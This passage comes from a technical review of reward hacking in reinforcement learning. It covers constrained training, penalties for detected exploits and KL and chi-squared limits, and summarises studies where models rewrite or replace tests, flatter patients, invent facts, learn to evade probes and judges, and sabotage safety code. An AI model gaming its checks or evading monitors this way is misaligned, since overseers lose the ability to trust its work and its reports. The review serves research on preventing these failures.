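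Their replacement learns only from safe/unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot in about 60% of comparisons. Since both the cost model and the penalty changed, the 60% figure doesn't show which change helped. The labels also mark any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which may make the model too strict with legitimate questions.

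Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to prevent reward exploitation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for wording similar to a reference reply and another for matching its intent. As either reward rose, an independent quality score improved and then declined. They called the turning point the proxy point and used it as a threshold, so that training would raise each reward to that level but no further.

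One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach at least its threshold. Each reward's multiplier drops to zero once that reward is high enough, but the reward can still drift upward while training focuses on the other reward. Another version requires each reward to equal its threshold, so its multiplier can turn negative and push an excessive reward back down.

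Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the turning points found by training on each reward alone. Finding the pair took either several training runs or a search within one run, and both methods needed the independent quality score. Moskovitz and colleagues report that the constraints improved that score, but it was an average of automatic measures of wording and variety, not a human judgement.

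*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends constrained training to models that also take images, and reports that on several benchmarks it balances helpfulness and safety better than ordinary human-feedback training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts constrained training to direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The paper proves bounds on both lost reward and excess cost, but leaves open whether they hold for policies defined by a network's parameters, as in all real language models.

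### Where limits fail

A program has to be able to measure the cost of each rollout. It can count deleted files, but it can't directly measure whether a reply respects what the user would have wanted. Detectors fill some of these gaps, but they raise false alarms, which cause problems when the budget is tight. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts, an agent that works honestly can't meet a budget of 1%. The multiplier keeps rising, and the agent may end up in the inaction trap because doing nothing is the only way to avoid flags. A budget of zero is worse because the measured cost can never fall below it, so the multiplier can never come down.

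An average limit also permits rare, severe violations. If costs are never negative and average at most $d$, the share of rollouts that cost $a$ or more is at most $d/a$. In the fast/slow example, this allows up to 25% of rollouts to cost 4, and the constrained optimum reaches that limit. To keep such rollouts to at most 1%, the designer would have to lower the budget to 0.04, or redefine the cost as 1 for rollouts that cross the severe level and 0 otherwise, with a budget of 0.01. Even then, the policy could fail on every prompt of a kind that makes up 1% of the training data.

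Negative costs weaken the limit further because very safe responses can offset a harmful one. Under a cost model like that of Dai and colleagues, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Pandit and colleagues criticise multipliers for working only on average, but their own penalty also applies to the average. They argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle because the worst response would dominate training.

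Finally, an agent can exploit a cost just as it can exploit a reward. If the cost counts deleted files, the agent can erase a file's contents by overwriting it without adding to the cost. In the lunar study, the slippage limit applied only to feet that pressed on the ground with more than a set force, so a robot could in principle slide a lightly loaded foot without it counting as slippage. A fixed weight limits how much the agent can gain by evading the measurement, but an adaptive multiplier keeps raising that gain until the measured cost meets the budget, whether the agent stops destroying files or only stops using the delete command.

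## Does penalising detected exploits work?

Evading the measurement is an even bigger risk when the penalised behaviour is itself a way of cheating. How well a penalty for a known exploit works depends on the detector. With a perfect detector, a penalty can sharply reduce hacking while the model still learns the task. Penalties that rely on realistic detectors work less well, and some have almost no effect.

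### Turning a known exploit into a reward term

A designer has to decide which behaviour counts as the exploit, how a program will detect it, and what happens to a flagged rollout. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task in which all three decisions mattered. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming problems. The model received a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and if the model's answer defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one. Without a detector, the model learned to exploit this in all ten training runs.

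In one study, a response counted as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. That definition works for measurement, because a correct solution deserves credit, but badly for training. In one experiment, all hacks were discarded before each update using exact labels, and the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The remaining rollouts included correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so training kept rewarding the replacement. A detector should therefore flag any response that replaces the tests, whether or not its solution is correct.

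A program can subtract a fixed amount from a flagged rollout's reward, replace the reward with a negative number, or discard the rollout. The first two lower the average reward for the exploit. Discarding removes the rollout from the group's average and from the update, so a flagged exploit doesn't affect the policy. Undetected exploits still keep their full reward, so discarding can slow the learning of an exploit but can't make it score worse than honest work.

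### What different detectors miss

Deterministic checks detect exact events, such as a changed test file. They are precise and take little compute, but they cover only events the designer listed. Heuristics use rough signs of the exploit, such as too many words in the wrong part of an answer. A judge model can recognise an exploit from a general description, but its error rate varies by task. Probes, which read the network's internal activity, take little compute but need labelled examples of the behaviour.

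Wong and colleagues tested judges and probes on three tasks before using them in training. The first was the coding task. In the second, a model answered patients' medical questions, some of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong one, and it learned to flatter patients. In the third, the model wrote short biographies. The reward weighted the number of facts twice as heavily as their accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts.

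The judges received a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the loophole. The probes were trained on examples of deception, flattery or invented facts in unrelated tasks.

| Task | Detector | Exploits caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% |
| Coding | Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% |
| Coding | Probe | 51% | 9.6% |
| Coding | Same probe, lower threshold | 88% | 39.7% |
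| Medical chat | Qwen3 235B as judge | 14% | 3.2% |
| Medical chat | Probe | 18% | 10.4% |
| Biographies | Qwen3 235B as judge | 29% | 25.4% |
| Biographies | Probe | 62% | 27.1% |

The same judge model caught two-thirds of the coding exploits but only one in seven of the medical ones. Replacing a test function leaves clear evidence in the code, whereas an answer that wrongly agrees with a patient can look like ordinary medical advice.

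### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and that the exploit always passes. The detector catches an exploit with probability $d$ and wrongly flags honest work with probability $f$. A flagged rollout gets $-p$ whatever its test results. An honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$. The average rewards are then

$$\text{exploit: } (1-d) - dp \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } s(1-f) - fp$$

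Honest work earns more when

$$p > \frac{1 - d - s(1-f)}{d - f}$$

provided that $d$ is greater than $f$. If the detector flags honest work as often as exploits, the penalty lowers both averages equally, so no size of penalty helps.

With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, the penalty must exceed about 0.48 if honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and about 1.01 if they succeed 5% of the time. Harder tasks need larger penalties because honest attempts earn less reward on average.

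There is also an upper limit, because false alarms make honest agents pay the penalty too. An agent that does nothing earns 0, assuming the detector never flags an idle rollout. Honest work earns more than that only if $p < s(1-f)/f$. At 5% success, this limit is 0.95, which is below the 1.01 needed to deter the exploit. Any penalty large enough to deter the exploit therefore leads to the inaction trap. A workable penalty exists only if

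$$\frac{s(1-f)}{f} > \frac{1-d}{d}$$

| Exploits caught | Honest work flagged | Workable penalties at 30% success | Workable penalties at 5% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3.43 to 5.70 | None |
| 50% | 5% | 0.48 to 5.70 | None |
| 50% | 1% | 0.41 to 29.70 | 0.92 to 4.95 |
| 90% | 5% | 0 to 5.70 | 0.06 to 0.95 |

At a 5% success rate, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% widens the range of workable penalties more than raising the detection rate from 50% to 90%.

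The formula assumes that false alarms are equally likely on successful and failed honest attempts, and that the exploit always passes. If the exploit passes only with probability $h$, then $h(1-d)$ replaces $1-d$ and a smaller penalty is enough. GRPO compares rollouts on the same prompt, so $s$ should be the success rate on that prompt, which may be close to zero even when the average over all tasks is high.

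The riskiest assumption is that the detection rate $d$ stays fixed. If an exploit has several versions, the agent can earn the most reward from the one the detector misses most often, so $d$ should be the rate for that version.

If the program subtracts $w$ from a flagged rollout's reward instead of replacing the reward, the exploit earns $1 - dw$ and honest work earns $s - fw$, so the condition becomes

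$$w > \frac{1-s}{d-f}$$

In the example with $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, this gives 1.56 at 30% success and 2.11 at 5% success. They are larger because part of the deduction only cancels the reward for passing.

### When the detector makes no mistakes

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested penalties in an environment where a program can recognise every hack. The model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. It edits two files, one with the puzzle and its answer and one with the test. It can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a hidden true reward checks the answer against the original puzzle.

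Only two of the eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task. But developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those kept had cheated. After training on them, two models that had not cheated before reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated on 96.3% of puzzles in the final evaluation.

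They then compared several remedies on that model. Penalties reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while an honest failure still earned 0. Other remedies added an instruction not to change the test, or removed the cheating examples from the imitation data.

| Remedy | Hacking | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
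| Inoculation prompting | Nearly 100% in training, almost none afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovered and kept rising |
| Imitation data without cheating | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |

With a perfect detector, hacking earns less on average than an honest attempt once the reward for a flagged rollout is below $s$, the success rate of honest attempts. If a hack still earns 0.75, honest attempts earn more only when they succeed more than 75% of the time, which may not happen until late in training. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better, but even the largest left a hack with a reward of 0.25, so on a puzzle the model couldn't solve, hacking still earned more than failing. Giving hacks zero reward would remove that incentive.

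Penalties also reduced cheating outside the puzzle environment. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of solutions that passed the visible tests by cheating fell from 0.38 to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

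The experiment used the hidden true reward to decide when to apply the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues argue that a simple file comparison would do the same job, because a model can cheat in this environment only by altering the test or the puzzle. A file comparison wouldn't work for the medical task, where the exploit changes no file.

Removing the cheating examples was the best remedy here, and the designer has to do it only once. But it isn't a complete solution, because two models learned to cheat without those examples. Khalifa and colleagues also compared the full set of remedies on only one model, so the ranking may not hold for others.

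### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach to a penalty. During training, the prompt tells the model that the loophole exists and how to use it. Developers remove this instruction before deployment. The method is intended to teach the model to cheat when the prompt invites it, rather than in general.

In Countdown-Code, inoculation almost eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, for both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. But true performance fell early and recovered only partly, probably because a model that cheats on nearly every training puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

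Containing reward hacking matters because it can lead to wider misbehaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Preventing the hacking was an effective remedy. Inoculation prompting also stopped the wider misbehaviour, even when the model still learned to hack.

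### When the detector also measures success

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used heuristics to penalise two shortcuts in medical exam questions. The prompt asked the model to reason inside one pair of tags and answer inside another. Some responses gave the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside the tags. The reward was

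$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format. To compute $P_{\text{answer}}$, a program compares an embedding of the reasoning section with embeddings of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

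These weights can be small because a model that skips its reasoning earns reward only when it can guess or recall the answer, so it gains much less than it would by replacing a test function.

Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 1,000 questions, and each was tested on 200 questions from the same dataset and 200 from another. The table shows how often the heuristics flagged a response.

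| Model and test set | Before training | Fine-tuned without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same dataset | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other dataset | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same dataset | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other dataset | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties helped Qwen on both datasets, but on one of them Llama had more violations with the penalties than without. Llama's accuracy on that dataset was also lowest with the penalties, at 15% compared with 20% without. The same heuristics set the penalty and measured the result, so the table can't show whether the models reasoned better or only avoided the phrases and word counts that trigger a flag.

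The human evaluation compared the penalised Llama only with the untrained one, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Its reported statistics are also inconsistent. Tarek and Beheshti say that people chose the penalised model's responses more than five times as often as the untrained model's in 150 comparisons, but they report a chi-square value of 13.36, and a split that uneven would give at least 23. The formula for $R_{\text{binary}}$ also gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, which is what the second shortcut produces. I would treat this study as an example of how to build such a reward rather than as evidence that it works.

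### Removing an exploit that a model has already learned

The methods described so far need a detector during the original training. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead try to repair a chatbot that has learned to exploit its reward model during training on human preferences.

The method first reconstructs what training rewarded. A scoring network receives one response from the trained chatbot and four from the model before that training. It learns to pick out the trained chatbot's response, which requires giving high scores to whatever training encouraged. The reconstructed reward's rankings correlated with those of the real reward models at 0.81 to 0.89.

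A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits each score into contributions from many features, such as repetition or refusal phrases. Beigi and colleagues count a feature as part of the exploit if, on known hacked responses, it raises the reward and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. This divides the reconstructed reward into $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{hack}}$.

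The study compared four repairs. The first trained on $R_{\text{clean}}$ alone, the second subtracted a multiple $\eta$ of $R_{\text{hack}}$ from the reward, and the third limited the average of $R_{\text{hack}}$ with an adaptive multiplier. The fourth, which needed the least compute, sampled several responses from the chatbot, chose one with a high clean reward and little exploitation, and trained the chatbot to imitate it.

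| Repair | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary length penalty | 1.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Remove the exploit component | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalise it | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constrain it | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Imitate clean responses | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

The first column comes from a synthetic setting in which the true reward was known. The other two measure excessive caution in a chatbot.

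Penalising the exploit probably worked better than ignoring it because the chatbot had already learned it. The repair includes a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the existing chatbot. As explained earlier, two responses with the same reward keep their old relative odds under this penalty, so training on the clean reward alone can leave an exploiting response as likely as before. Subtracting $\eta R_{\text{hack}}$ multiplies the odds of each response by a further factor of $e^{-\eta R_{\text{hack}}/\beta}$, which makes exploiting responses less likely.

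The differences between penalising and constraining are small and are reported without error ranges, so the table can't show which is better. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so somebody has to recognise it first.

### What happens with imperfect detectors

Wong and colleagues used their coding task to test how a detector's mistakes affect training. When they subtracted 3 from the reward for each flagged response, as much as a correct response earned, most runs still ended in hacking. Training with the judge as the detector left the model slightly better at programming than before, while training with the probe left it slightly worse.

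They also simulated detectors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. A simulated detector with 90% accuracy catches 90% of hacks and flags 10% of honest responses. The model solved about 35% of problems honestly around the time hacking took hold, so an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 1.25 under this detector, compared with 0.8 for a hack. The same calculation for the other detectors uses their error rates before training.

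| Detector | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Hacking received more reward than honest work under both real detectors before their error rates changed, so the penalties were too small from the start. But penalty size alone doesn't explain the results, because hacking had an even larger reward advantage under the 70% simulated detector than under the judge or the probe, yet the simulated detector suppressed hacking at least as well.

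The remaining difference is that the simulated detector's errors are random, so the model can't learn which hacks the detector will miss. Training against a real detector can teach the model to evade it, so the detector can become less accurate as training continues. Its accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the penalty will work.

**Penalty strength.** Wong and colleagues tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the correctness reward, varied the detection threshold, and tested penalties that grew with the detector's score. Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking at all. Stronger ones suppressed it better but gave the model more incentive to evade the detector. When a penalty proportional to the probe's score had twice the weight of correctness, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the penalty. False alarms helped cause this form of the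 inaction trap, because honest but incorrect answers that the probe flagged scored below useless answers that it didn't.

**Discarding flagged rollouts.** With the probe, discarding flagged rollouts avoided the extra incentive to escape detection, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, discarding had no advantage over a penalty. The main benefit of discarding is that false alarms do less harm, because a wrongly flagged honest response is dropped from training rather than penalised. A designer can therefore use a more sensitive detector, but discarding many rollouts leaves fewer to learn from.

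Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems with easier ones, which raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a detector, the share of runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

Part of the reason is how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose one response in a group of 16 hacks the tests and receives the same reward as a correct solution. If all the others fail, its advantage is about 3.87. If eight others succeed honestly, its advantage is about 0.88, and training reinforces each honest solution as strongly as the hack. Easier problems also reduce the penalty needed. With the judge's initial error rates, the minimum penalty falls from 1.25 times the reward for correctness at a 20% success rate to 0.80 times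 at 49%.

A designer who needs a model to solve hard problems can't remove those problems from training. Wong and colleagues suggest making the problems harder as training progresses, but they tested only fixed sets of problems. They also tried rewarding models for the share of tests they passed, which had no clear effect on how often the models hacked.

They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks, using easier problems, more sensitive detectors, and either a stronger judge or a probe whose flagged rollouts they discarded. In medical chat, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with training without a detector, and the improved probe by 22.4 points. Both reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe wrongly flagged about 48% of honest responses in the benchmark, so a penalty would have punished many of them.

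In the biography task, the improved judge lowered hacking by 86.2 points, while the improved probe lowered it by only 9. The probe detected 68% of invented-fact responses in its benchmark, but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. These results all come from one small model that wrote no reasoning before its answers, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

### Designing around the detector's weaknesses

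A designer should choose a detector that stays accurate during training, even if another scores better beforehand. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate as judges on the coding benchmark (85.2% and 85.7%), but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Static tests did not reveal these differences, so short training runs are probably a better way to compare judges.

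Training a probe on actual examples of the exploit also helps. Wong and colleagues trained one on hacked responses from three unprotected runs. It suppressed hacking both when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, its readings still shifted in the model's favour, so a designer can't assume it will keep working in longer training.

Detecting such shifts requires checks that play no part in the reward. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, so every flag was a false alarm. The share of responses flagged fell from about 60% to almost zero, which looked like success. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a saved set of known hacks, its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed many hacks if they had appeared later.

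A second judge is not enough as the independent check. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%. The judges seem to share weaknesses, so the check should use a different kind of evidence. In the coding task, a designer can run the solutions against the original tests in a separate environment. Where no exact test exists, human reviewers can examine a random sample of responses, including ones that nobody flagged.

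Repairing the environment is better than penalising the exploit when the designer knows how to repair it. In the biography task, the repair was to stop counting the number of facts twice. A model trained with the corrected weights scored 0.49 for accuracy, compared with 0.32 for the best judge penalty and 0.11 for training without a detector. Khalifa and colleagues recommend making test files read-only and removing cheating examples from imitation data. These changes remove opportunities to cheat, while a penalty depends on catching each attempt.

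Designers should also keep a model's written reasoning out of the reward. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties based on this reasoning failed to stop hacking and made the reasoning less informative. A separate monitor can use the reasoning to find exploits, but only if the reasoning still reflects what the model is doing. Other work suggests that penalties on the final answer alone can also affect the reasoning, so keeping it out of the reward doesn't fully protect it.

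## How are exploits that nobody foresaw limited?

A penalty for an exploit works only if there is a detector for that exploit. Designers can also limit exploits they didn't foresee, by penalizing the policy for moving away from a model they trust or by reducing what it gains from very high scores. These terms also suppress some good behaviour, because they affect unusually good answers as well as exploits.

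### Charging for distance from a trusted model

The most common term of this kind is the KL penalty. The policy starts as a copy of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a language model that has learned to imitate good answers, and training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

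The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The weight $\beta$ is the reward that one extra nat must bring to be worthwhile. The best policy is the one given earlier, now written with its normalising constant $Z(x)$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

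This follows from writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The term $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A correct answer scores 1, a vague one scores 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives a padded, wrong answer a score of 2. The reference model writes the correct answer 30% of the time, the vague one 69% of the time and the padded one 1% of the time.

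| $\beta$ | Correct | Vague | Padded | Average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 51.6% | 43.7% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 20.0% | 15.8% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 34.9% | 1.5% | 63.6% | 1.62 | 2.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 4.59 |

Lowering $\beta$ helps at first, because most of the probability that leaves the vague answer goes to the correct one. The share of correct answers peaks at 64.4% when $\beta$ is about 0.47, then collapses as $\beta$ falls further, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The odds of the padded answer against the correct one start at 1 to 30 and are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the two answers are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.29.

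The penalty discourages the padded answer only because the reference model rarely writes it, since the formula has no term for padding itself. The penalty is much weaker for an exploit that the reference model already uses often, and it is as strong for a rare correct answer as for an equally rare exploit.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the policy against a small model and scored it with the large one.

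They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

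Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so the two methods need different KL budgets.

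In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the true reward. Its effect was like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. On that evidence, the penalty only helps a designer choose how far to let the policy diverge from the initial one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same general shape in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

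Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Up to small corrections, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

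where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A budget much above $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks exploitation. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 extra nats.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and one in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data give little reason to prefer either. The experiments also selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The same budget has yet to be tested in reinforcement learning.

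### When a small divergence hides a large exploit

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, wrote the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error $X$ and asked how often extreme errors occur under the reference model. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

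$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{\lambda t} \Pr(X > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time and very occasionally produces a response with an enormous proxy reward.

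In a hypothetical example, one reward model's errors exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed), and another's with probability $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed). A policy copies the reference model, except that the error exceeds $t$ in a fraction $10/t$ of its rollouts. This raises its average proxy reward by at least 10.

| Error threshold $t$ | Share of rollouts | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
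|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.68 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in average proxy reward incurs a smaller KL penalty as the exploit gets more extreme. In the last row, 9,999 out of 10,000 rollouts are ordinary, so the average true reward barely changes while the average proxy reward rises enormously. The closed-form solution also fails, because $Z(x)$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and no best policy exists.

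If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. For example, padding makes an answer worse and also makes a reward model overestimate it.

The theorem shows that a catastrophic policy exists, but not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although scores on random text were ambiguous for one of them. They also searched for adversarial text and found a response scoring about 1.9 above average. Using it in 1% of rollouts would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. So the failure was not a practical danger for those models, but a reward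 such as profit or page views could easily have heavier tails.

### Penalising unusual situations

A different divergence closes this loophole. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true goal in ordinary behaviour. Their definition of reward hacking therefore requires a correlation $\rho > 0$ between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement is much weaker than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability, which almost no proxy meets.

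The penalty uses the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, which is the policy's visit counts scaled to sum to 1, and the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence penalizes the ratio between the two policies, rather than the logarithm of that ratio as KL divergence does. In the heavy-tailed example, the square root of the chi-squared divergence is about 100, 316 and 3,162 in the three rows, so a more extreme exploit now receives a larger penalty.

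Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's gains over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The bound follows from splitting the standardised proxy into $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward. Maximising the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda$ equal to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, maximises this lower bound. If the bound is positive, the true reward has improved, but the bound may never become positive, and estimating $\rho$ requires some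 measurements of the true reward.

Penalising differences in the states that policies visit, instead of in their action probabilities, matters in long tasks. In a simulation of blood sugar control, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because the proxy reward penalised insulin use. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the small reductions added up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. No formula directly gives the difference between the two policies' visits, called the occupancy divergence, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it from the output of a second network trained to tell those visits apart.

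The method was tested on a chatbot, on three of Pan and colleagues' settings, and on a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher numbers are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
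|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
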